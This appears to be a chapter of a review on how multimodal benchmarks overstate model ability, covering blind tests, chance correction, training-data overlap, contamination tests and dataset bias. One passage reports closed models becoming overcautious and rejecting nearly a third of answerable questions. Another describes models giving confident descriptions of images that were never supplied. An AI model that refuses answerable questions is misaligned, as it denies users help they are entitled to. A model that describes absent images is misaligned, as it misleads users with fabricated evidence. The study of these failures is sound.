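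To find out which patterns the questions contain, Brown and colleagues also trained a random forest (a collection of decision trees) on hand-chosen features. On VSI-Bench's questions about object size, almost all of its success came from one feature, the average size of that type of object in the training folds. Dishwashers in the test average 90.4 cm along their longest side, with a standard deviation of only 3.4 cm, so guessing the average is nearly always close. The average is a poor guess for ceiling lights, which average 71.8 cm with a standard deviation of 55.8 cm. Benchmark designers can use this information to remove the dishwasher questions or look for dishwashers of unusual size.

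Some of the measured pattern could come from several questions being about the same room. But when Brown and colleagues kept all questions about a scene in the same fold, the gain on VSI-Bench fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points. The gain on CV-Bench is less stable, ranging from 13 to 18 points depending on the run and how the questions are divided into folds.

A model can learn these patterns without ever training on the test itself. Brown and colleagues generated 10,000 new questions from VSI-Bench's templates, using different rooms, and trained the open model LLaVA-Video-7B on them. Its VSI-Bench score rose from 36.7% to 57.1% with the video and from 25.9% to 44.7% without it. The higher score with the video is therefore weak evidence that the model became much better at judging space.

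### Removing biased questions

Brown and colleagues also use the bias scores to prune a test. They remove a batch of questions with the highest scores, run the diagnosis again on the rest, and remove another batch. They have to repeat the diagnosis because each removal changes the patterns in the remaining questions. If "2" is the answer to most counting questions and the designers remove many of those, another number may become the best guess. The process stops after a set number of questions have been removed or when no remaining score exceeds a threshold.

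Removing questions can change the vision-blind gap even if the questions are poorly chosen, so Brown and colleagues compared each pruned test with a version that had the same number of questions removed at random. The clearest result came from pruning VSI-Bench with hand-written rules instead of the automatic loop. The rules removed 54% of the questions. For the LLaVA-Video-7B model trained on the 10,000 extra questions, the blind score fell from 44.7% to 32.0% and the score with the video fell from 57.1% to 48.7%. The gap widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points, while random removal left it at 12.4 on average. The automatic loop, applied within each type of question, widened the gap to between 14.1 and 14.7 points.

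The benefit varied by model. The gap widened substantially for only two of the seven models, those with the highest original blind scores, and it shrank by half a point for LLaVA-OneVision-7B. On MMMU, removing the 100 questions with the largest gains widened that model's gap from 6.7 to 7.5 points, which is within the range that 1,000 random removals produced. This fits the finding that MMMU has few patterns to learn.

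Pruning also changes what a test covers. The hand-written rules removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones, so Brown and colleagues released the pruned version as a separate test instead of a replacement. Which questions are removed also depends on the diagnostic. Of the 1,132 questions that either the language model or the random forest picked for removal, only 68 were picked by both. A single bias score is therefore weak grounds for deleting a question, though the average over the whole test is more reliable.

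### Answers about images nobody supplied

In *Mirage*, a Stanford University study, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested how large commercial models respond to questions about a missing image when nobody mentions that it is missing. They wrote 200 questions, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", in 20 categories and sent them without images. Another model, GPT-5, judged whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The researchers counted replies that did neither as mirages, meaning confident descriptions of images that do not exist.

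All the models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Telling the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, a common instruction in tests of this kind, raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most of them. The descriptions were specific and inconsistent. When asked to identify the tissue on a non-existent microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

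Asadi and colleagues then tested four models on six established benchmarks, three of them medical, with and without the images. On average, the models kept 70 to 80% of their usual accuracy without the images. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across individual benchmarks, with the medical ones at the upper end. The prompts named the benchmark, and this alone raised Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy on two of the medical tests. Some of the accuracy without images may therefore come from test material in the training data.

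A model can score well on a visual benchmark by learning patterns in the questions and answers, without seeing the images. Asadi and colleagues tested this on ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. They trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions and answers from the public training set, without the X-rays. On the held-out test questions, it beat all the large multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model's original weights were released about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have seen the test questions before. However, its training questions were produced in the same way as the test questions, so it could learn patterns that helped predict the answers without learning to read X-rays. Brown and colleagues found the same kind of weakness in VSI-Bench.

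The wording of a blind test also affects its result. Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the same questions but told it that the image had been removed and that it should take its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of 30 subject categories, better in 5 and equally well in 2. They infer that a model may work differently when it answers as if an image were present, using patterns that it doesn't use when told to guess. But the added text also told the model to rely on its knowledge and give a reason, which could itself change the answers, and they report the comparison for only one model. Whatever the cause, a blind test that tells a model to guess can miss questions that the same model answers correctly when the prompt doesn't mention the missing image.

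He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, found a related effect of wording when a photograph was present but lacked the evidence needed to answer. When asked the question directly, eight open models declined to answer in 11.4% of cases and three closed models in 16.3%. When asked whether the question was answerable, the open models recognised the problem in 78.0% of cases and the closed models in 94.9%. The closed models also became overcautious, rejecting almost a third of the questions that the photograph did answer.

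### How much of a blind score is luck

The ratio that Asadi and colleagues use, blind accuracy divided by accuracy with the image, includes lucky guesses in both numbers. GPT-5.1 answered 829 of the 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro correctly without the images, or 47.9%, and 76.0% with them. The ratio is

$$\frac{47.9}{76.0}\approx 63\%$$

The questions in this version of MMMU-Pro have four options, so a model that guesses at random would get 25%. Subtracting that from both scores gives

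$$\frac{47.9-25}{76.0-25}=\frac{22.9}{51.0}\approx 45\%$$

Even a model that guessed at random without the images would have a ratio of 33% if it scored 76% with them. GPT-5.1's blind performance is still substantial after correcting for chance, but the image accounts for more than half of the model's gain over guessing.

The correction also affects one of the main claims made by Asadi and colleagues, that every model's blind accuracy on every benchmark was larger than the extra accuracy it gained from the images. GPT-5.1's raw results on MMMU-Pro fit this claim, with 47.9 points blind and 28.1 gained from the images, but the subtraction lowers the blind figure to 22.9, which is less than the gain. Their counts from a later experiment contradict the claim even without the correction. On MicroVQA, a test about microscope pictures, Gemini-3-Pro answered 335 of 1,042 questions (32.1%) correctly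 without the image, while the images added 36.7 points.

Subtracting 25% assumes that the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters, or that the model picks all four equally often. In the legal benchmark described above, Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% without the questions because it answered "A" to 92% of the items, and "A" was correct for 29% of them. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* therefore recommends subtracting the score that each model's own letter preferences would produce.

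Blind scores can also be low. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, collected 540 images with their original questions from 21 public benchmarks and had a language model judge the replies. Six open models answered 40 to 69% of the questions correctly with the image and only 5 to 9% without it. Without the image, they did about as badly on four new sets of questions about the same images. All six models are fairly small, and the blind test left out the commercial models, which have more stored knowledge to draw on.

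### The B-Clean filter

Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean for comparing a chosen group of models. Each model first answers the whole benchmark without images. Testers then remove every question that at least one of the models answered correctly and compare the models on the remaining questions with the images. Asadi and colleagues applied B-Clean to three models on three benchmarks.

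| | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA-MM | MicroVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions before → after | 1,730 → 428 | 2,000 → 514 | 1,042 → 240 |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 65.5% → 41.1% | 61.5% → 15.4% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 81.0% → 72.8% | 77.8% → 52.3% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.0% → 68.2% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 63.5% → 22.1% |

The filter removed 75.3% of MMMU-Pro, but a large share of this would happen by luck. Suppose three models know nothing about the questions and guess independently among four options. Each has a three in four chance of getting a question wrong, so the chance that at least one of them gets it right is

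$$1-\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^3=\tfrac{37}{64}\approx 58\%$$

The filter would remove 58% of a test that had no shortcuts. With ten such models, it would remove 94%. The percentage removed is therefore a poor measure of a benchmark's quality, and Asadi and colleagues themselves caution against using it that way.

Removing questions that a model guesses correctly without the image also lowers the scores that models get with the images. For example, a test might have 1,000 four-option questions with no clues in the text. A model finds the answer in the image for 600 of them. For the other 400 it makes the same guess that it would have made without the image, and a quarter of these guesses are right, so it scores 70%. In the blind test it gets 250 right by luck, 150 among the 600 and 100 among the 400. The filter removes those 250. The model answers 450 of the remaining 750 correctly, a score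 of 60%. Its score has dropped by 10 points, though the test had no shortcuts and the model's ability to use the images is unchanged.

The same calculation, applied to the real MMMU-Pro scores, predicts 68.0% for GPT-5.1 and 74.7% for Gemini-3-Pro after filtering, close to the 67.1% and 72.8% that Asadi and colleagues measured. For Gemini-2.5-Pro it predicts 57.3%, far below the actual 68.2%. A drop of 8 or 9 points is not evidence of shortcuts by itself, but the two close matches don't prove that luck caused the drops, because all three models did much better than chance in the blind test.

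Luck can't explain the much larger drops on MicroVQA. With five options per question, the calculation predicts 51.9% for GPT-5.1, but the measured score is 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing. A model can score below chance because the filter removes questions where the text leads it to the right answer and keeps those where the text leads it to a wrong one. If the model still follows the text when it has the image, it will do worse than guessing on the remaining questions. Only 240 questions are left, so the 4.6-point shortfall from 20% could also be partly chance.

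Filtering out questions that a model can answer without the image can raise the share of questions with wrong answer keys. A model seldom arrives at a wrong key by reasoning from the text, so these questions are more likely to remain. If 5% of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions had a wrong key and the filter removed none of them, those 52 questions would make up 22% of the remaining 240.

Asadi and colleagues point out that filtering changed the ranking on two of the three benchmarks. Both times, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapped second and third place, but the gaps between them after filtering, 1.1 and 2.0 points, were well within the sampling error for so few questions. Filtering also barely changed the order of the models in MMGist. Asadi and colleagues say that B-Clean scores are relative and should not be compared with those of models that took no part in the filtering.

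Testers could reduce the effect of luck by repeating the blind test with the options in different orders, as MMBench does. If they removed a four-option question only when a model got it right in all four orders, then with three models guessing at random they would remove about 1% of the questions instead of 58%.

### Two kinds of mirage

Asadi and colleagues treat mirages as one phenomenon, but *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) argues that there may be two. In the first, which the paper calls textual bias, the model works out the answer from the question and ignores visual information. In the second, a spurious image, the model forms an internal representation of visual content that isn't there and answers from that. Rewriting the questions could deal with textual bias but probably not with spurious images.

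They looked for evidence in the internal activations of two open models, the numbers a network computes while producing its answer. They labelled a reply as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image, and as not mirage-like if the model replied that it couldn't answer without one. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the label from the activations produced when the image was present. On pairs of questions with nearly the same wording, probes for the smaller model, Ovis2.5-2B, were right 75% of the time on VQA-RAD, a test about medical scans, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that used only the text of the replies reached 62%. On MedXpertQA, another medical test, the probe beat the text classifier by about one point.

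Probes given the difference between the model's activations with and without the image scored much higher, up to 97%. This is less impressive than it looks, because the labels also came from comparing the model's behaviour with and without the image.

To estimate how much the question text helps a model, Ben-Levi and colleagues compare the probability of the correct answer *a*\* given the question *Q* with its probability given an empty prompt, "What is the answer?" (written $Q_\emptyset$):

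$$\mathrm{PHI}(Q)=\log p(a^*\mid Q)-\log p(a^*\mid Q_\emptyset)$$

They call this the Prior Harnessing Index. For Ovis, it averages 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, so the question typically makes the correct answer about 3.3 times as probable. On VQA-RAD it averages −0.41, meaning the question text makes the correct answer less probable. Ovis still produces mirages on VQA-RAD, which Ben-Levi and colleagues take as a sign of spurious images. They call the division into two kinds a hypothesis and describe the evidence as correlational. To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to alter the activations and see whether the answers change.

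### Which evidence a question needs

A blind test sorts questions into those that a model answers without the image and those that it doesn't. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, sort them more finely with a method called SRCoD. It extends the item response theory described earlier. SRCoD gives each model several abilities and each question several difficulties, and it uses results from four conditions: image and text together, image alone, text alone, and neither. The probability that model *i* solves question *j* under condition *c* is

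$$P_{ijc}=\sigma\left(\phi(c)^{\top}(a_j\odot\theta_i-b_j)\right),\qquad \phi(c)=(1,\;c_v,\;c_t,\;c_vc_t)$$

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The variable $c_v$ is 1 if the model receives the image and 0 if not, and $c_t$ does the same for the text. Through the vector φ(*c*), these values switch on a base term, a visual term, a textual term and a term for using both together. For each term, the vectors θ, *a* and *b* hold the model's ability, the question's discrimination and the question's difficulty, and ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication.

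SRCoD uses the fitted probabilities to determine which kind of evidence matters most. Suppose models solve a question 25% of the time with neither input, 30% with the image alone, 35% with the text alone and 85% with both. Using both adds 50 points over the better single input, so the question needs both, and Zhang and colleagues call it synergistic. If the text alone gave 80%, the question would be text-dominant. A question is redundant if either input is enough. One example asks for the capital of Wyoming and shows a map with Wyoming highlighted, so a model can get "Cheyenne" from the words or from the map.

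Results from a small group of models may reflect those models' weaknesses more than the question. SRCoD therefore also uses the content of each question to estimate how the relevant information is divided between image and text. It can then correct this initial estimate using the models' results.

Zhang and colleagues tested SRCoD on 3,000 questions that people had classified after trying them with the image alone, the text alone and both. SRCoD matched the human label for 61.3% of them, compared with 55.8% for the next best method and 25% for random choice. An error rate of almost 40% is too high to delete questions based on its labels alone. SRCoD also depends on the available models. If they all interpret molecular diagrams badly, for instance, it overestimates how much a question needs image and text together.

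Caption substitution is a simpler test, which replaces the image with a written description. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reasoning*, tried this with eight open models on nine benchmarks, using captions written by one fixed model, and calculated two ratios:

$$\text{Visual dependence}=\frac{A_{\text{image}}-A_{\text{none}}}{A_{\text{image}}},\qquad \text{Caption substitution}=\frac{A_{\text{image}}-A_{\text{caption}}}{A_{\text{image}}}$$

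*A* is the accuracy under each condition, which can be with the image, with no image or with the caption. Visual dependence is 1 minus the ratio that Asadi and colleagues use, so it has the same problem with lucky guesses. A high value for caption substitution means, despite the metric's name, that the caption is a poor substitute for the image.

On MMMU, the eight models averaged 46.5% with the image and 42.7% without it, a relative drop of about 8%. On RefCOCO, where the model must describe a marked region of a photograph, removing the image lowered the average from 73.5% to 1.6%. Average accuracies on RealWorldQA, WorldVQA and SPARKLE-TSP were below 10% even with the images, too low for the relative drops to mean much.

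Replacing images with captions shows how much of the visual information a model needs can be put into words, which a blind score cannot show. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 56.2% on MMMU with the images, and its published ratios imply about 44% without them and 53% with captions, so the captions recovered roughly three quarters of what the images had added. For this model, MMMU does require information from the images, but most of it can be put into words. Many MMMU images, such as a table of production costs, are easy to transcribe, but spatial scenes are harder. In one scene, the caption described a small yellow cube, half hidden behind another object, as cylindrical or rounded, and the model that read the caption answered "a cylinder". A low score with captions can therefore result from inaccurate captions as well as from questions that need the image itself.

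### Blind success and the use of the image

A correct answer without the image shows that the image was unnecessary for that question, but not that the model ignores the image when it has one. In the Wyoming example, a model that reads the map and one that uses only the words both answer "Cheyenne", and both can still do so without the map. Asadi and colleagues say they do not claim that models never use images. GPT-5.1's 28-point gap on MMMU-Pro shows that it uses them for many questions.

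To find out whether a model uses a particular image, testers have to keep the question the same and change the image so that the right answer changes, as VQA v2 does with its paired images. If the model still answers "red" after a green apple replaces a red one, it isn't using the colour in the image.

Brown and colleagues note that text-only tests can't detect patterns that involve the image. A model with a low blind score may need the image to answer and still rely on the wrong part of it, such as a background that usually appears with the correct answer.

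## Overlap between training and test data, and scores on new images

Even a question that can only be answered by looking at the image can be a poor test if the model has already trained on that image and its answer. This is hard to rule out, even in a zero-shot test, when the training set is hundreds of millions of images crawled from the web, because many test sets also come from the web. For example, ImageNet's photographs came largely from the photo site Flickr, and CLIP's training data also included many Flickr photographs.

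Training data crawled from the web may contain a test photograph, a very similar picture, or many other pictures of the same kind of object. If it contains a copy of the test photograph, the model can recall the answer. Learning what pelicans look like from many other pictures of pelicans is legitimate, but "zero-shot" then overstates how unfamiliar the category is to the model.

### Searching for copies

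Developers could delete test images before training, but they would need to know in advance every test that anyone might later run. Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on everything and measured the overlap afterwards. For each of 35 test sets, a program looked for near-duplicates in the training data, and the researchers inspected the matches and chose a similarity threshold. This divided each test set into overlapping and clean images. If *f* is the share of overlapping images and *A* is accuracy, then

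$$A_{\text{all}}-A_{\text{clean}}=f\,(A_{\text{overlap}}-A_{\text{clean}})$$

The left side estimates how much the overlap inflated the score. The median overlap was 2.2%, and nine test sets had none that the program could find. The largest inflation was 0.6 points, on the bird-species test Birdsnap, where 12.1% of the images overlapped. CLIP therefore scored about 5 points higher on the overlapping images than on the others (0.6 / 0.121). On Country211, which asks where a photograph was taken, 21.5% of the images overlapped, but this raised the score by only 0.2 points. The captions of these duplicates often didn't mention the place, so they didn't give CLIP the answer.

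Nobody can check how many copies the program missed among 400 million images. The overlapping images may also be easier or harder than the rest. In Kinetics-700, a set of video clips, many of the overlapping images were black transition frames, and accuracy on the overlapping part was about 20% lower. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) criticises the analysis for assuming that the overlapping and non-overlapping images are otherwise alike.

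Searches for exact matches also miss altered copies of test items in the training data. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on text-only language models, describes experiments in which masked or otherwise altered copies raised scores almost as much as clean ones.

### Removing similar images

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, studied training images that resemble test images as well as those that copy them. They measured the similarity of two images as the cosine between their vectors from a CLIP encoder. One test set, ImageNet-Sketch, consists of drawings of ImageNet's categories. LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of these drawings, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION recognised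 35% of the drawings with no similar image in LAION and up to 69% of those with a duplicate.

This correlation doesn't prove that the lookalikes caused the success, since a common subject has more lookalikes and may also be easier. To find out, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the lookalikes and trained new models from scratch. For each drawing *t*, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every web image *x* that was closer to the drawing than that:

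$$\text{delete } x \text{ if } s(t,x) > \max_{z\,\in\,\text{ImageNet}} s(t,z)\ \text{ for any drawing } t$$

They started from 201 million images, a reduced version of LAION plus ImageNet's training set, and deleted 8.3 million lookalikes. Accuracy on the drawings fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained only on ImageNet, with the same score on ordinary photographs, would be expected to reach about 14%. The lookalikes therefore account for roughly 5 points of the original model's 36-point lead over it. The same procedure lowered accuracy by 3.4 points on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings and other renditions, and made almost no difference on four other test sets.

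Deleting the lookalikes left many drawings in the training data. If the test had a drawing of a dog, drawings of cats could remain, and the model may have combined what it learned from them with what it learned from photographs of dogs. The experiment therefore rules out lookalikes as the main reason for CLIP's success, but it doesn't show how CLIP would do if it had never seen a drawing. Handwritten digits are closer to that case. Radford and colleagues found almost nothing in CLIP's training data that resembled the images in MNIST, a classic test set of handwritten digits, and CLIP classified only 88% of them correctly. A simple linear classifier trained on the raw pixels did better.

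### How often a concept occurs

Even when the training data contains no lookalikes of the test images, a model has usually seen the kind of object it is asked to name. To count how often, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, searched public training sets of 3 million to 400 million image-text pairs for 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets. They counted a pair only if the caption named the concept and an image-tagging model also found it in the picture. Either check alone would have been unreliable, because in 5 to 36% of pairs, depending on the training set, the caption and the picture had no concept in common.

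For the ten CLIP models they tested, accuracy on a concept rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of its count *n*:

$$\text{accuracy}\approx a+b\log_{10} n$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model recognises a concept 30% of the time after 1,000 pictures and that *b*, the gain from each tenfold increase in pictures, is 15 points. It would reach 45% with 10,000 pictures and 60% with 100,000, so the first 15-point gain takes 9,000 more pictures and the second takes 90,000. If the relation also held as the training set grew, doubling the whole set would add only 15 × log₁₀ 2, or about 4.5 points. The line can't continue indefinitely, since it would pass 100% at about 46 million pictures.

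More than two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the training sets. Udandarao and colleagues built a test of 290 of the rarest, including the worm snake and the tropical kingbird, using 130,000 images that they checked by hand. All 40 CLIP models they tried scored lower on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points, though the gap tended to be smaller for larger models.

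The relation between a concept's frequency in the training data and the models' accuracy on it held even after the 50 million images most similar to the tests were deleted from a training set of 200 million. It also held for models trained entirely on synthetic images and captions. But no experiment varied one concept's count while keeping everything else fixed, so part of the relation may reflect other differences, such as whether a concept has a distinctive name. Whatever the cause, a high average zero-shot score is little reassurance to a company that wants to recognise a machine part rarely pictured online.

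### When the training data is secret

Outsiders can't search the training data of most commercial models, so they look for signs of contamination in the models' answers. Asadi and colleagues found one such sign when naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy. To check whether a detection method works, researchers deliberately train a model on test items and see whether the method detects the contamination.

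*Both Text and Images Leaked!* (Song, Lai and colleagues, 2024) describes a test for multiple-choice questions that moves the right answer to another position. The researchers expected a model that had memorised a question to remember the order of its options. They added 1,340 test questions from the science benchmark ScienceQA to the training data of LLaVA-1.5-7B. The model's score rose from 61.4% to about 70%, but shuffling the options lowered it by only 2 to 3 points. For image captions, which have no options, they translated each caption into Chinese and back, and compared how well the model filled in missing words before and after.

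Such small signals are hard to separate from chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the twelve models that Song and colleagues then tested, lost 2.4 points on the ScienceQA test questions when the answer options were shuffled. They class this loss as partial leakage. Shuffling changed 12.4% of the model's answers from right to wrong, so it must have changed about 10% from wrong to right. With 1,340 questions, the 95% interval for the loss is about 2.4 ± 2.5 points, which just includes zero. The model's 5.3-point loss on 2,000 ScienceQA training questions is too large for chance, but either leakage or a preference for certain option letters could produce it.

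Shuffling the answer options can miss even severe contamination. In *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained the open model Qwen2-VL-7B on MMStar three times, which raised its score from 62.0% to 99.0%. When a correct answer was required under every rotation of the options, the contaminated model lost 6.3 points and the original lost 6.1. The contaminated model had presumably memorised the answers themselves instead of their letters. Blind tests, which withhold the images, were also unreliable. Similar training raised LLaVA-v1.5-7B's score from 37.8% to 50.7% with the images but lowered it from 19.4% to 8.7% without them.

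Park and colleagues propose changing the image so that a different option becomes correct, such as by changing the speed limit on a road sign from 35 to 45. GPT-4o describes the altered scene, an image generator redraws it with the same outlines, and people discard any picture that doesn't clearly support the new answer. The original Qwen2-VL-7B did better on the altered MMStar questions, scoring 78.2%, partly because the new pictures often show the decisive detail more clearly. The contaminated version's score fell from 99.0% to 56.0%.

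This method flagged every contaminated model in the main experiments, but accidental leakage is likely to be milder. In a more realistic trial, Park and colleagues mixed RealWorldQA, a test about everyday scenes, into 665,000 other training examples and trained LLaVA on the mixture once. The model then scored 1.8 points lower on the altered images than on the originals, a difference of 8 questions out of 440, which is too small to rule out chance. The leak also hadn't raised its score on the original questions. The method also assumes that the altered questions are no harder than the originals. A model that already answers nearly everything correctly has little room to improve, so a few badly drawn pictures could make it look contaminated.

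Test questions can also leak as text, before a model has received any images. Song and colleagues gave MMStar questions without pictures to the language models inside several multimodal models and told them to say when they didn't know. The language models still answered between 3.4% and 25.6% of the questions correctly. Song and colleagues take this as evidence of leaked text, but general knowledge could explain some of the correct answers, as it probably does for MMMU.

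### Rebuilding ImageNet

Testing on new photographs avoids most of the work of searching for overlap with the training data, provided the new photographs are comparable with the old. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to make such a test, called ImageNet-V2. They took 10,000 photographs uploaded to Flickr in about the same period as ImageNet's and had crowd workers check them under the original instructions. Models trained on ImageNet were still 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new photographs than on the original test.

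Years of tuning models to the old test set would be an obvious explanation. But then the newest models, with the most tuning behind them, should have lost the most, and they lost slightly less than older ones. Chance could explain only about one point. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they could almost restore the old scores by keeping only the easiest candidates. The ranking of the models barely changed, and their accuracies fell close to a straight line:

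$$A_{\text{V2}}\approx 1.11\,A_{\text{ImageNet}}-20.2$$

The line matters because a model with a better ImageNet score will usually also do better on new images. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore measure how far a model rises above what its standard score predicts. They call this effective robustness:

$$\rho = A_{\text{new}}-\beta(A_{\text{standard}})$$

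Here β is the curve fitted to ordinary ImageNet models. Of the 204 models tested, only those trained on larger and more varied data had positive effective robustness on several kinds of new images. The gains on sets such as ImageNet-V2 were about 1 to 2 points. One model trained on 300 million images scored slightly below the curve, so more data did not guarantee positive effective robustness.

CLIP did much better. Mayilvahanan and colleagues list scores for three CLIP models of the same size, and the ImageNet-V2 formula gives each model's expected accuracy.

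| Training data | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, expected | ImageNet-V2, measured | Effective robustness | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 63.4 | 50.2 | 56.0 | 5.8 | 44.1 |
| 200 million pairs from LAION | 62.1 | 48.8 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 44.8 |
| The same 200 million plus ImageNet's training set | 68.7 | 56.0 | 59.7 | 3.7 | 44.0 |

Adding ImageNet's own training images, about 0.6% of the total, raised the ImageNet score by 6.5 points but did not raise the ObjectNet score. Similarly, when Radford and colleagues trained a classifier on CLIP's vectors using ImageNet's labels, its accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4% on ImageNet but fell by 3.8 points on ObjectNet. A higher score on a standard test after training on that test's training set is therefore poor evidence of improvement on other tests.

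ObjectNet shows everyday objects from unusual angles and against varied backgrounds, and it shares 113 categories with ImageNet. Its creators reported that accuracy was about 40 to 45% lower than on ImageNet. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) argues that the models had to classify whole cluttered scenes instead of the object alone. Some of the drop may therefore come from uncertainty about which object to name. Taori and colleagues note that a substantial drop remains after accounting for problems with the labels.

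### Where CLIP's advantage comes from

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once, so Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested the possible causes of its robustness separately. They recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs, then trained one model on the images with these captions and another on the same images with the ordinary labels. The captions did not make the model more robust. They also turned captioned web photographs into an ordinary labelled set by searching the captions for category names. A classifier trained on this set, without any language model, was nearly as accurate as a model trained with CLIP's method.

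Training set size doesn't explain the advantage by itself either, because training on a random part of the same data lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. Fang and colleagues conclude that the variety of the images is the main cause, and that captions help indirectly by letting developers use varied images nobody has labelled. But their best model trained on the recovered captions reached only 31.5% on ImageNet, so this part of the evidence comes from weak models.

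*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* suggests that CLIP may have scored well on the new tests because its training data contained similar images, though it examined only a small subset of that data. But stronger evidence comes from Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who retrained CLIP without these lookalikes and found accuracy on ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet almost unchanged.

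These results are for models from 2022 and earlier, but newer work gives no reason to assume that the problem has gone away. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that foundation models did well on datasets with artificially controlled shifts but were often less effective on real-world data. Adapting a model to a particular task also remains risky. *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (2025) describes one remedy. Averaging the parameters of the original CLIP with those of the adapted version keeps much of the benefit of both.

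*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) still treats ImageNet-V2 as a test of natural distribution shift. But ImageNet-V2 has been public since 2019, so any later crawl may include it. A good score from SigLIP 2 is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than the same score was from the original CLIP. ObjectNet has some protection. Its licence forbids using it to tune any model and requires a one-pixel red border around images posted online, according to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022). The border makes copies easier to find if people comply.

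### Private and renewed tests

A test can stay out of a model's training data if its questions are secret or newer than the model. Radford and colleagues could be sure that ObjectNet had not leaked into CLIP's training data because ObjectNet's photographs were taken after that data was collected. *MMBench-Live* (2026) also relies on new questions, in a benchmark for multimodal language models. Its makers keep updating the benchmark because, they argue, fixed tests are more likely to leak into training sets as those sets grow.

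Keeping a test secret makes its errors harder to find. Outsiders discovered ImageNet's wrong labels because they could look at the images. If 12% of the labels in a private test were wrong, the errors might go unnoticed for years. Users have to trust whoever runs the test. The test is also not completely secret, since testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to its developer's servers.

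When a test set is renewed, scores from different years stop being comparable. The same model scored 82.9% on ImageNet and 72.2% on ImageNet-V2, even though Recht and colleagues had copied the original procedure as closely as they could. Testers can correct for this by running several older models on each new edition, as long as those models remain available. New questions also offer little protection if they come from old templates, as Brown and colleagues' extra questions for VSI-Bench showed.

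Recht and colleagues mention a design that would avoid much of the trade-off, though they knew of no example for ImageNet or CIFAR-10. The makers of a test collect twice as many items as they need, divide them at random, publish one half and hide the other for several years. Both halves are then equally hard, so a model that does clearly better on the public half has probably benefited from that half being public. When the makers release the hidden half, anyone can check its labels.

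## Backgrounds and other cues that stand in for the object

Testing a model on new photographs prevents it from recalling the test images, but the model can still use shortcuts. If pelicans nearly always appear beside water in both the training data and the test, a model can score well by recognising the water. The link between water and the label "pelican" is a spurious correlation, because water accompanies the label in the data but does not define it. Large image collections contain many such correlations, and networks are very good at finding them.

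### Telling datasets apart

In 2011, Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros trained a classifier to name which of 12 popular datasets a photograph came from. It did much better than chance, which it could not have done if every dataset were a fair sample of the visual world. Torralba and Efros concluded that each dataset had its own bias in subjects, photographic style and framing.

In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the experiment with three much larger collections: YFCC (Flickr photographs), CC (captioned web images) and DataComp (captioned images from a general web crawl). They trained a network on a million images from each. It correctly identified the source collection of new images 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Accuracy was above 62% for all 20 ways of choosing three collections out of six. When they instead divided a single collection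 at random into several "datasets", the network could only memorise the training images.

A network with only 7,000 parameters identified the source collection of 72.4% of images, while 20 human experts averaged 45.4%. In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) suspected that networks were using something people don't notice. The collections store images at different sizes, and resizing them all to 224 by 224 pixels leaves faint traces of the original size. They gave three trained networks 1,000 meaningless textures generated at 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, and the networks assigned between 746 and 831 of them to DataComp. When the textures were 640 by 640 pixels, a size typical of CC, the networks assigned only about half to CC.

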